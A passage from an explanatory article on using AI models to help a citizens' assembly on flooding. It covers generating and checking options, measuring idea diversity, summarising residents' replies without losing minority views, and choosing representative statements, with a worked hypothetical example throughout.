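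Real people also have ideas that a model is unlikely to find. De Freitas and colleagues note that some of the most original products come from users who built something themselves because existing products didn't meet their needs. Much of what these users know comes from practice and was never written down. The flood assembly should therefore try to find a real person for each stakeholder it simulates. It invites two tenants to its next meeting. They like the idea of new rented homes but insist that these be within walking distance of the school, and one mentions that she moved her kitchen upstairs after the second flood.

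### Letting members add again

Members now read the model's suggestions and add any that one member proposes and another seconds. Everyone then writes silently for another ten minutes. The organisers should schedule this for a fresh meeting, because teams in the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran often turned to the tool when time was short, and one participant said that they were then less critical of it.

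Concrete cases can help at this point. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied university students writing rules on using AI in their courses. Students who argued over specific cases produced rules with more support and agreement than those whose software did not guide them to use cases. The study measured support, not the range of options, but a facilitator could easily use the same method, for example by asking how each option would help a wheelchair user if the street flooded at three in the morning. In the flood assembly, one member develops the tenant's remark into a plan to convert ground floors to storage. Another combines the upstream fields with flood doors, since the fields might keep floods shallow enough for the doors to work.

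### Checking feasibility without losing unusual ideas

Someone has to check whether these options could work, but this step tends to eliminate unusual ones. De Freitas and colleagues describe research showing that people who say they value creativity still associate new ideas with impracticality. Policy Synth filters out solutions it classifies as unworkable before ranking the rest. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) proposes using past votes to help shortlist projects, which could disadvantage a project unlike any earlier one.

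A safer check is to ask what would have to change for an option to work. The hydrologist and the council's engineers can mark each option as possible now, possible if something specific changes, or physically impossible. They remove only the impossible ones, and members can question the expert who removed them. Expensive options stay on the list, because members may decide the money is worth spending.

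The timing of the feasibility check also matters. De Freitas and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators who judged feasibility before novelty selected ideas that were better on average but less varied, while those who judged novelty first selected ideas that were more varied but worse on average. The flood assembly needs one excellent option more than a dozen decent ones, so members should pick out the ideas that interest them before the engineers speak. Participatory budgeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly gives rough ideas some time to become proper proposals before city staff review them. In the 2026–27 cycle, according to the City of Cambridge, residents had until October to suggest ways to spend $500,000, and volunteers began researching and prioritising their ideas. City staff review need, impact, feasibility and cost only in January.

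A model should not recommend which options to reject. In a field experiment that De Freitas and colleagues describe, evaluators were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, especially its rejections, when these came with written reasons, but they were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Recommendations without reasons did improve decisions, so De Freitas and colleagues suggest withholding the reasons. That may suit a company screening products, but an assembly must be able to say why it dropped an option. The model could instead write the strongest case for each option, for the engineers to read before they judge it. It could also supply rough scores. *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025) compared GPT-4's ratings of climate policies with people's and provisionally concluded that a model can provide a baseline until better data arrive.

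Precedents need a separate check. A volunteer or librarian should open the original source and confirm that the place exists, that it did what the model described, and that the results were as reported. If the precedent is false, the assembly should delete it and keep the idea. One of the three towns the model named as examples of flooding farmland has no such scheme, but the fields upstream might still be able to hold the water.

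The assembly now has 12 options, each with its provenance, the record of who or what it came from:

| Option | Where it came from | What the first check found |
|---|---|---|
| Build a flood wall | Council | Possible now, but may send water downstream |
| Relocate the nearest households | Council | Possible if the council finds land |
| Raise houses and make a floodable park | Member, first round | Possible now for detached houses, uncertain for terraces |
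| Fit flood doors and valves | Member, first round | Possible now, but only helps in shallow floods |
| Clear the culvert and dredge | Member, first round | Possible now, but needs repeating |
| Pay upstream farmers to let fields flood | Model, from precedents | Possible if farmers agree; two of three precedents confirmed |
| Build a ring wall around the school | Model, from the school objective | Possible now, but leaves most homes exposed |
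| Set up an insurance fund and build nothing | Model, from the repairs objective | Possible if an insurer will back it |
| Buy houses as owners choose to sell | Model, by changing the timing of relocation | Possible now, but could take decades |
| Build rented homes on higher ground first | Model, speaking for tenants; amended by two tenants | Possible if there is land near the school |
| Convert ground floors to storage | Member, second round, from a tenant's remark | Possible if planning rules change; unsuitable for bungalows |
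| Combine upstream fields with flood doors | Member, second round, building on a member's idea and the model's | Depends on the farmers |

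## Measuring and restoring variety in the list of options

The flood assembly began with two options and now has 12, but a longer list is not necessarily more varied. Organisers therefore need a way to check how varied a list is and some idea of what to do when it is too narrow.

### Why different groups get the same list

People usually judge a model by a single list, which can mislead them. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for ten fitness product ideas each. They classified every idea by the type of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form it took. The people's ideas covered 208 different combinations of these features, and the model's covered 89.

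Yet a single list from the model was about as varied as a single person's, with each further idea adding about one new category in both cases. The model's lists resembled each other because they all began with similar ideas. In random groups of ten people, the first ideas covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, compared with 8.7 in groups of ten model sessions. The average for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was only 4.2, and ten identical ideas would cover 3, since every idea falls into three categories.

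Deng and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is the loss of what they call knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a different small part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows seasonal migrations. A model's training blends the writing of millions of people, and later training on human preferences averages across the people who gave them, so every session draws on the same blend.

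The other mechanism is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones, as they do in people. A model generates each word based on the text so far, so later items in a list tend to resemble the first ones. For example, a list of flood measures that opens with a wall may continue with other barriers.

If the list is good, it may not matter to the flood assembly that a town 50 miles away gets the same one. But suppose the 40 members sit at eight tables and each table consults the model. If six tables return with the same suggestion, it will look as though six groups reached it independently. The region also loses out if every river town tries the same measure, because nobody learns whether a different one works better.

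Having several AI agents generate options together doesn't solve the lack of variety. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents write 1,000 research proposals in each experimental setting, 50 on each of 20 topics, and used the Vendi score to estimate the number of distinct ideas. As the groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored only 4.65. Chen and colleagues blame the way agents interact, since agents tend to treat agreement as a sign of being right. Splitting the agents into subgroups kept more serious criticism going late in the discussion.

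Chen and colleagues did not repeat these experiments on policy questions, where a single model's answers were less varied to begin with. They consider low variety appropriate there because they think such questions have a true answer or a consensus. This may be right for calculating how high a wall must be, but not for choosing between a wall and a park. Agents seem to agree quickly about policy. All 1,000 deliberations that Anthis and colleagues simulated on how to govern groups of AI agents ended at the earliest possible round. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) also reports homogeneity among models discussing citizens'-assembly topics.

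### Counting kinds and checking objectives

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) follows an established framework that divides diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across those kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another).

The effective number of kinds combines variety and balance. Someone sorts the options into kinds and calculates 1/Σp², where p is each kind's share of the list. The result equals the number of kinds if all are equally common, and it falls as one kind comes to dominate.

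Suppose a model returns 50 options, of which 40 are barriers and the other ten are each of a different kind. The barriers' share is 0.8, and its square is 0.64. Each of the other kinds has a share of 0.02, and their ten squares add up to 0.004. The squares total 0.644, so the effective number is 1/0.644, or about 1.6. Now suppose members write 12 ideas spread evenly over six kinds. Each share is 1/6, the squares add up to 1/6, and the effective number is 6.

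The model's list still contains 11 kinds, compared with six in the members' list. A member who skims it will see mostly barriers, but a facilitator who groups the barriers together will find ten other ideas worth having. The plain count is therefore worth reporting next to the effective number. An entropy-based version of the formula gives rare kinds more weight and would score the model's list at 2.6.

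The flood assembly's own list looks like this:

| Kind | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Keep water out | Flood wall; ring wall around the school | 2 |
| Move people | Relocation; buying houses as owners sell; rented homes on higher ground | 3 |
| Adapt buildings | Raised houses with a park; flood doors; ground floors as storage | 3 |
| Send or store water elsewhere | Upstream fields; culvert and dredging; fields with flood doors | 3 |
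| Pay for damage | Insurance fund | 1 |

The effective number is 4.5, up from 2 for the council's original pair, but it depends on how finely people sort the options. If the members treat clearing the culvert as a separate kind, it rises to 5.1. Two people should sort the list independently and discuss where they differ, and anyone comparing two lists should use the same kinds for both.

Members can also mark which options would serve each of the seven things they want to protect. This may reveal a gap that counting the kinds of option would miss. Only one option, the rented homes, was designed with tenants in mind, and it depends on finding land near the school. If there is no such land, the list has no workable option designed for tenants, however varied it is. The members could then ask for more options that would serve tenants.

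### Measuring distance between texts

Sorting by hand works for 12 options but not for thousands, so researchers usually rely on text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If each text is pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is 1 for the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The mean pairwise distance is the average of these distances over all pairs (66 pairs for 12 options), and a higher average means a more varied list.

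Embedding similarity depends on wording as well as meaning. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people both suggested eating more fruit but phrased it differently, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both proposed by the model, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

The choice of baseline can also exaggerate the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random, which mostly responded to different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that answers to the same request had a typical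 similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas.

This criticism does not account for all of the similarity. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 for similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did in the reanalysis. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers in a small pilot but set them aside because they suspected that AI had written most of them. A similarity score for flood measures therefore means little unless someone has also scored residents' answers to the same question.

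### What happens when AI supplies the ideas

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) includes a human baseline. In 2021, before chatbots were common, 50 business students thought up products for college students that would cost $50 or less. The researchers compared 200 of these ideas with 200 from GPT-4, which generated half of its ideas after being shown six successful examples. College-age people then said how likely they would be to buy each product.

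GPT-4's ideas were better on average. Their estimated purchase probability was 46 per cent when GPT-4 was prompted without examples and 49 per cent with them, against 40 per cent for the students' ideas, and GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 most popular ideas. Its ideas were also much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 without examples and 0.43 with them, compared with 0.22 for the students'. When the researchers had a model rewrite all 400 ideas, 80 to 90 per cent of the gap in similarity remained, so little of it was due to wording.

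In this study, the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy it. This matters less for an assembly, which needs only one excellent option and can discard the rest.

GPT-4 worked alone in that comparison. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled studies of people working with AI and found that their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied than those of people working without it. That is a large effect, but it comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 participants.

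The stage at which AI enters seems to matter a great deal. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as living in a very messy room. Some wrote unaided. Some received five AI-written metaphors that they could use, change or ignore. Others wrote their own metaphor and received help only with explaining it. About half were native English speakers. Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its condition, so a lower score means more variety:

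| Writers | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI helps explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Variety fell when AI supplied the ideas and hardly changed when it only helped explain them. Non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', but the difference was too small to detect when AI supplied the ideas.

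A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing how they had been written. AI ideas made both groups' metaphors more apt and better explained, and made native speakers' metaphors more original. Originality improved most among the weakest metaphors. An assembly member who worries about looking foolish therefore has good reason to borrow the model's idea, but if everyone does, the assembly has fewer ideas to choose from.

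### An experiment where AI increased variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Their 844 volunteers gave 3,414 answers to questions such as how to use an old tyre. Before answering, each person read and ranked example ideas. In the control condition, all six examples came from earlier participants. In other conditions, ChatGPT had written a few or many of them. Each new answer became an example for the next people in that condition, and the sequence started over after every 20 answers.

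People's answers differed more from each other when many of the examples came from AI. The effect, measured by Cliff's delta (0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum), was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled as such and 0.26 when they were not. When only a few examples came from AI, there was little or no effect. Average creativity, as scored by a model trained on human ratings, did not change in any condition.

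The difference in control groups probably explains much of the disagreement with Dong and Yakura. Their control group wrote without seeing anyone else's ideas. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group, people read each other's ideas, and their answers grew more alike as the experiment went on. AI examples seem to have interrupted this trend. AI ideas may well reduce variety compared with people thinking alone and increase it compared with people copying each other.

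The participants also used AI differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues studied what they call passive exposure, in which people come across AI ideas among others without being told to use them. Dong and Yakura's writers received suggestions for their specific task, could ask for more, and could submit one unchanged, which made adopting a suggestion much easier. No experiment has varied both the baseline and the type of use, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

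Both results support the order the flood assembly followed. Members first wrote alone, when AI suggestions could have reduced variety the most, and saw the model's ideas only after they had started reading each other's. *Timing Matters* (2025), a study of writers, likewise recommends delaying a model's help until people have produced their own ideas. The assembly might do better by giving each table a different selection of the model's suggestions, so that the 40 members don't all start the second round from the same few.

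### Remedies and what they cost

Several methods make a model's ideas more varied. In the table below, distance is the mean pairwise distance in Terwiesch and colleagues' study. The students in that study scored 0.773, and GPT-4o with a plain request scored 0.679. Combinations are those that Deng and colleagues counted, with the human figure in brackets. The human figure is lower in some rows because those comparisons used 83 people instead of 99.

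| Remedy | Distance | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.679 | 89 (208) |
| Give each session a random, ordinary persona | 0.757 | 208 (208) |
| Draft short ideas, revise them to differ, then write them out | 0.698 | 152 (196) |
| Combine personas with drafting and revising | – | 240 (196) |
| Add a random practical constraint | 0.735 | – |
| Start from problems that people identified | 0.739 | – |
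| Pool models from four companies | 0.763 | – |

Personas work by giving each session a different starting point. Personas of ordinary people, such as a nursing student on night shifts, did better than those of famous fitness entrepreneurs, which reached only 164 combinations. The advantage was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a persona also increased fixation, because the model kept returning to that person's concerns. Drafting and revising counteracted this, so the two methods work well together. The same instruction to revise did not help people, so there is no reason to impose it on members.

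It is less certain that personas can match real people. Dong and Yakura built a persona from each writer's background and ran the personas on three models. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, and the most varied simulated group reached 75 per cent of the variety of people writing without AI. Their task differed from that of Deng and colleagues, and they measured variety with embeddings. On one of Deng and colleagues' own embedding checks, even personas combined with revision scored below people. Adding personas takes little effort and improves on a plain request, but it does not justify inviting fewer residents.

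Pooling several companies' models came closest to the students, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But the best single model in the pool scored 0.756 on its own, so pooling mainly saves organisers from having to find out which model is best. Jiang and colleagues also found similarities between models, which is another reason not to expect too much from pooling.

Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o the students' ideas and asked for different solutions to the same problems. This method scored slightly lower than using personas, but it suits an assembly better because members can see how a suggestion relates to what someone said. The flood assembly could use it with its 110 cards. If a member wrote that her father cannot climb stairs, the model could suggest ways to keep him safe during a flood.

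Members who are more comfortable in another language could write in it first and translate afterwards. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native speakers with access to AI chose to use it in their own language. Their metaphors had a similarity score of 0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers. These differences are small, and the non-native speakers chose which language to use, so the result is only suggestive. The metaphors written in their own language were only slightly less apt, and the writers' originality ratings improved. An assembly that already has interpreters could adopt the practice at almost no cost.

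Other methods worked less well. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, increased Deng and colleagues' count only from 89 to 97, and still higher settings produced gibberish. Asking GPT-4o twice to make its ideas bolder reduced the distance to 0.575, partly because it kept adding scents to the products. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked for one idea in each of 100 fresh sessions, the distance fell to 0.452, as expected if every session starts from the same place. Asking for many more ideas helps, but slowly. With 1,000 ideas instead of 100, the average distance from a student's idea to the model's nearest idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, but someone would have to read 900 more ideas.

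Neither Terwiesch and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues report whether their remedies made the ideas better or worse. Chen and colleagues compared quality, and their most varied groups of agents scored 7.88 out of 10, against 8.50 for the least varied, though a model did the scoring. A loss of that size would be acceptable for a list that members and engineers will check anyway.

Organisers should also be wary of remedies that change only the wording of the options. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety almost tripled, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. After trying a new prompt, organisers should have the results sorted into kinds before concluding that it worked.

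### Options that share an assumption

Even careful sorting can miss a more serious similarity between options, a shared assumption about the problem. "Build a flood wall" and "Pay upstream farmers to let fields flood" share few words, so an embedding would probably place them far apart, and the flood assembly sorted them into different kinds. Yet both assume that the water comes from the river. If the district floods because heavy rain overwhelms its drains, neither will help much.

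Members can look for such assumptions by asking what would have to be true for each option to work, then grouping the options by their answers. In the flood assembly, all three options for moving people depend on affordable housing being available elsewhere. A model can draft the first answers, but it may overlook an assumption that shaped its own suggestions, so people who know the district should add their own. One of the tenants remembers that in the last flood, water came up through her shower drain while the river was still well below its banks. The hydrologist needs to find out how many other homes flooded that way before she models any of the 12 options.

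## Condensing many contributions without losing minority views

The flood assembly writes to households in the district to find out how the water gets in, asking what happened in the last flood and what the city should do. Forty reply, most with about a page. Four describe water coming up through the drains while the river was still below its banks, and they want the city to enlarge the storm drains and install a pump, which none of the assembly's 12 options would do.

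A model condenses the replies into a short paragraph: residents want better protection from the river, some would move if they could have a home nearby, others fear losing their neighbours, and a few are worried about local infrastructure. Nothing in it is false, but a member who reads only this paragraph will not learn that the infrastructure worry was about the drains, so she cannot propose doing anything about them. Condensing therefore helps determine which options are considered. Beth Noveck argues more generally in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026) that each time an institution compresses what people tell it, some of what they said becomes visible and some disappears.

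A summary of many contributions may omit something only a few people know. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US regulations, found that industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority, and unions about safety. No single group raised every concern, so a summary that leaves out one group can lose a whole type of concern.

### How well models represent minority opinions

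Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 free-form opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one question, then rated a summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

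The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings so they could score many more summaries. Its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they compared it with. The 18 models they tested scored between 0.55 and 0.62 out of 1 overall. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100, then levelled off.

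To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model represented the people who said yes worse than it represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on the question about tariffs, slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst models. It was about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers think the gap was larger for tariffs because fewer people held minority views, so the models overlooked them more easily.

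People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, and the scoring model agrees only moderately with human raters. An average gap also doesn't show whether the models described every minority view slightly less well or left a few out, which would be much worse for an assembly looking for options.

### Why the order of contributions matters

Zhu and colleagues also warn that models are sensitive to the order of opinions, but they do not measure this in their main results. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested for this effect with 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one for abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, and its summaries tended to be closest in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was modest and statistically clear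 on only one of three measures.

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. Standard scoring methods can penalise a fair paraphrase more than the omission of a speaker, so the researchers had another model extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, then compared this with the original speech.

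The models generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate poorly, and two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of them. The Claude models favoured early speakers and the small models favoured late ones, while speaking order had little effect on GPT-5. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" made no significant difference.

Summarising in layers (hierarchical summarising) worked better. With one layer, the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal), then combined the results. With two layers, it also summarised the material under each heading across all the speeches before writing the final version. The table gives approximate scores for speakers at different points in a debate, calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' regression. A perfect match would score 1.

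| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one layer | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two layers | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4, all at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, one layer | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, two layers | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With two layers, Claude's summaries represented speakers more evenly, partly because they represented the first speakers less well. With Phi-4, one layer mostly helped the last speakers, and representation became more even only after the second layer.

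Layers did not solve the problem for speakers of less widely used languages. The models represented them less faithfully even when working from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that these translations had already lost some meaning, because the Parliament often translates through a third language. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, since the sample contained few speeches in these languages and the software that compares texts handles them less well.

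Layering also revealed a partisan gap. Without it, Phi-4 had left out so many speakers that the researchers could not compare parties. With layering, Phi-4 covered the debate more evenly but represented left-of-centre parties better than others, as the Claude models also did. The gap in the Claude summaries came mainly from including more of what left-of-centre speakers said. The analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for the length or style of speeches, so some of this gap may reflect how different parties speak. Organisers should check again for gaps between groups after fixing the order effect.

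Order seems to matter less in newer and larger models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the document containing an answer at different points among 20 documents. Accuracy varied with position by about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8 for the smallest model tested, and models that reason at length before answering did better still. But finding one answer is simpler than representing 40 people fairly, so it is still worth testing whether the order of contributions affects the result.

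### Who decides what a contribution is about

A model can process every contribution in the same way and still file it under an unhelpful theme. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported the rule 93 to 96 per cent of the time. But all four agreed on the main argument for only 1.4 per cent of comments, and they gave three or four different themes for 78 per cent. When a convenience-store worker complained that food would spoil, one model labelled the comment as inventory waste and the others labelled it as a problem for small businesses.

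A letter about a shower drain could similarly end up under "plumbing", and people looking for the cause of the floods would miss it. Giving the models an expert's list of 17 categories raised full agreement to 30 per cent, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed disagreement without resolving it. They recommend keeping each model's label and having a person read the comments on which the models differ. One human annotator reconsidered 40 comments after seeing the models' labels, and nine of the new labels expressed themes that were in neither the annotator's nor the models' original labels.

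### A procedure for condensing

The facilitator first has the model summarise each reply separately under the same headings: what happened, what the writer wants done, why, and a short quotation. The model then groups the entries under each heading before drafting anything. The writers' requests need their own heading because new options come from them.

The facilitator repeats the grouping and drafting several times, putting the replies in a new random order each time. Forty replies have too many possible orders to try them all, but five runs will show whether the result is stable. The facilitator should keep any view that appears in at least one draft. If a view has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in each draft, it has a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five, assuming the runs are independent. Shuffling will not help if the model blurs a view every time, so at least one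 run should use a different company's model.

Members should agree on a rule for rare views before they see a draft. If they dropped everything that fewer than five people mentioned, they would lose the point about the drains. A better rule is to keep any view that suggests a new option or gives a reason an existing one might fail, even if only one person holds it. This will let in some odd proposals, but the engineers can check them later.

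A rare view also needs its own line in the summary. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that merging minority concerns into one collective statement can increase coverage while hiding the disagreement. Writing statements to win agreement is a separate task, which the assembly should leave until it has found out what people think.

Next, each line needs links to the replies behind it. The simplest method is to number the replies and ask the model to cite them. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, caution that a model may cite one source when it combined several, overlook sources in the middle, or ignore the instruction. But this method did almost as well as their more elaborate one in an experiment where they planted a false document among five. When the model then gave a wrong answer, its citations identified the false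 document about 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 86 per cent for their method.

The model's citations are therefore a reasonable first draft for a person to check. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of source links in summaries, distinguishes between checking whether each link is good and checking whether the linked sources fully support the line. Suppose a line reads "Four residents blame the council for the drains." The links may lead to the right four replies, but the line is wrong if none of those residents blames anybody.

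Finally, the people who wrote the replies should see the summary lines linked to their replies and be able to correct those lines. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes a procedure in which a participant who objects to a line submits her original contribution and up to 100 words of explanation, and the system offers two or three alternative wordings. She can use it to challenge only how the summary represents her own view, so challenges to the rest of the process need separate rules. Few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents had written, so a facilitator should also phone anyone who holds a rare view, which in this case means four calls.

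### Deleting a contribution to see what changes

A link can show that a reply and a line are about the same thing, but not that the reply influenced the line. To test for influence, Zaghouani proposes knockout regeneration, which deletes a contribution, has the model write the passage again, and checks what changes. For 40 replies this takes 41 runs, one with all the replies and 40 that each leave out a different reply. The leave-one-out method in *Jevidence* (2026) takes the same number.

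Zaghouani's paper proposes a system but reports no results from a working one. Its worked example about disabled passengers is hypothetical, and its costs are estimates. One estimate is that the removal tests would add 50 to 60 per cent to the cost of tracing sources by similarity alone.

The test can mislead when several people make the same point. If the facilitator deletes one of the four replies about drains, the line will probably remain because of the other three. Deleting each reply in turn would then suggest that none of them mattered, so the facilitator should also delete all four together.

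A model's wording also varies from one run to the next, so a changed sentence may be due to chance. Running the model on the full set several times shows how much the drafts differ when the input stays the same. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the generated text fixed, removing one source at a time and measuring how the model's probabilities for each next word change. This method requires access to those probabilities.

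A line can also survive in the summary because the model would have written it anyway, a problem that *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to address. Suppose "older residents need help to evacuate" still appears after the facilitator deletes every reply that mentions it. The model may have supplied the line from general knowledge, in which case the assembly should not present it as something residents said.

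Removal tests start from what is in the summary, so they are poor at finding what is missing. If deleting a reply doesn't change the summary, somebody has to read the reply to find out whether the model ignored it or other people made the same point.

### Checking the summary of the 40 replies

Zaghouani suggests automating part of this check by using embeddings to compare each group of contributions with the closest line in the summary and flagging any group that scores below 0.7. Zaghouani recommends adjusting that threshold to match human judgement. A vague summary line about infrastructure might still pass because it is on the right subject.

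Another model may not judge the summary reliably. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose between pairs of summaries. Swapping their order reversed the choice in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the model.

With only 40 pages, two volunteers can read everything in about two hours and list the views before they see the draft. If they read only ten pages chosen at random, they would have a 30 per cent chance of missing all four replies about drains. An organiser with thousands of replies would have to sample, and reading about 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a view that one person in a hundred holds.

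For simplicity, suppose each reply has one main view:

| Main view | Replies | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the river out | 19 | Yes |
| Would move to a home nearby | 11 | Yes |
| Keep neighbours together | 6 | Yes |
| Water came up through the drains; enlarge them and add a pump | 4 | Only as "local infrastructure" |

The draft covers 36 of the 40 replies, or 90 per cent, which sounds good. But it has lost the only new option. An average is therefore a poor pass mark, and the assembly should require the summary to state every view that its rule protects. To pass, the summary must include:

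- what the four households saw, including that the river was below its banks
- what they want the city to do
- the number of replies, four out of 40, without implying that a tenth of the district agrees
- links to all four replies, which together support the line

The line should also disappear when the facilitator deletes those four replies and runs the summary again.

The draft doesn't meet these requirements, so the volunteers replace the phrase about infrastructure with a line that does. When the facilitator phones the four households, one adds that it rained hard for hours before the water came up, which the hydrologist needs to know. A member then proposes larger storm drains and a pump as the assembly's thirteenth option.

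## Drafting shared statements and choosing a shortlist

The flood assembly has 13 options, too many for the hydrologist to model or for 40 members to compare carefully, so it needs a shortlist. It also needs short texts that set out what people think. A group statement expresses what a group, or part of it, can endorse, and a slate is a short list of statements chosen to represent everyone. A model can draft dozens of statements in minutes. In two prominent systems, a model also does much of the choosing between drafts, by predicting what people would approve of.

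### Writing a slate that represents everyone

Fish and colleagues call their approach generative social choice, after social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. It treats every statement that anyone could write as a candidate, whereas an ordinary election has a fixed list. Nobody can vote on an endless list, so a model answers two kinds of query. For a generative query, it tries to write the statement that a given number of people in a group would rate most highly. For a discriminative query, it predicts how one person would rate a particular statement, based on what that person has written.

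Suppose the organisers want five statements to represent the 40 residents who wrote to the assembly. Each statement has to stand for eight people, and the process runs like this:

1. The model writes a statement that makes the eighth-highest rating among the 40 residents as high as possible. In other words, it looks for something that at least eight of them would like a lot.
2. The model predicts all 40 ratings, and the process assigns the statement to the eight residents with the highest ones.
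3. The process sets those eight aside and starts again with the other 32, until it has five statements and every resident has one.

If the model answered both queries perfectly, the slate could not ignore any large enough group with a common view. Fish and colleagues call this guarantee balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, k the number of statements, uᵢ(α) person i's rating of statement α, and ω(i) the statement assigned to her. The guarantee says that no group S, alternative statement α and rating level θ can meet all three of these conditions:

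| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| size of S ≥ n/k | The group is large enough to deserve a statement (here, eight people) |
| uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S | Everyone in the group would rate the alternative at θ or higher |
| uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S | Everyone in the group rates her assigned statement below θ |

To prove this, suppose eight residents would all rate some other statement at least 5 out of 6, but all rate their assigned statements below 5. In the first round that assigned a statement to any of them, all eight were still available, so the model could have written the statement they liked. At least eight people must therefore have rated the statement it did write 5 or more. The process assigned that statement to the eight people who rated it highest, so each of them rated it at least 5. At least one of them belonged to the original group, which contradicts the assumption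 that everyone in that group rated their assigned statement below 5.

The guarantee does not protect groups smaller than n/k. A slate of five statements could satisfy it and still leave out the four households that saw water come up through their drains. A slate of ten could not leave them out, provided the four agree on a statement. Members should choose the length of the slate themselves, because it determines how small a minority is protected.

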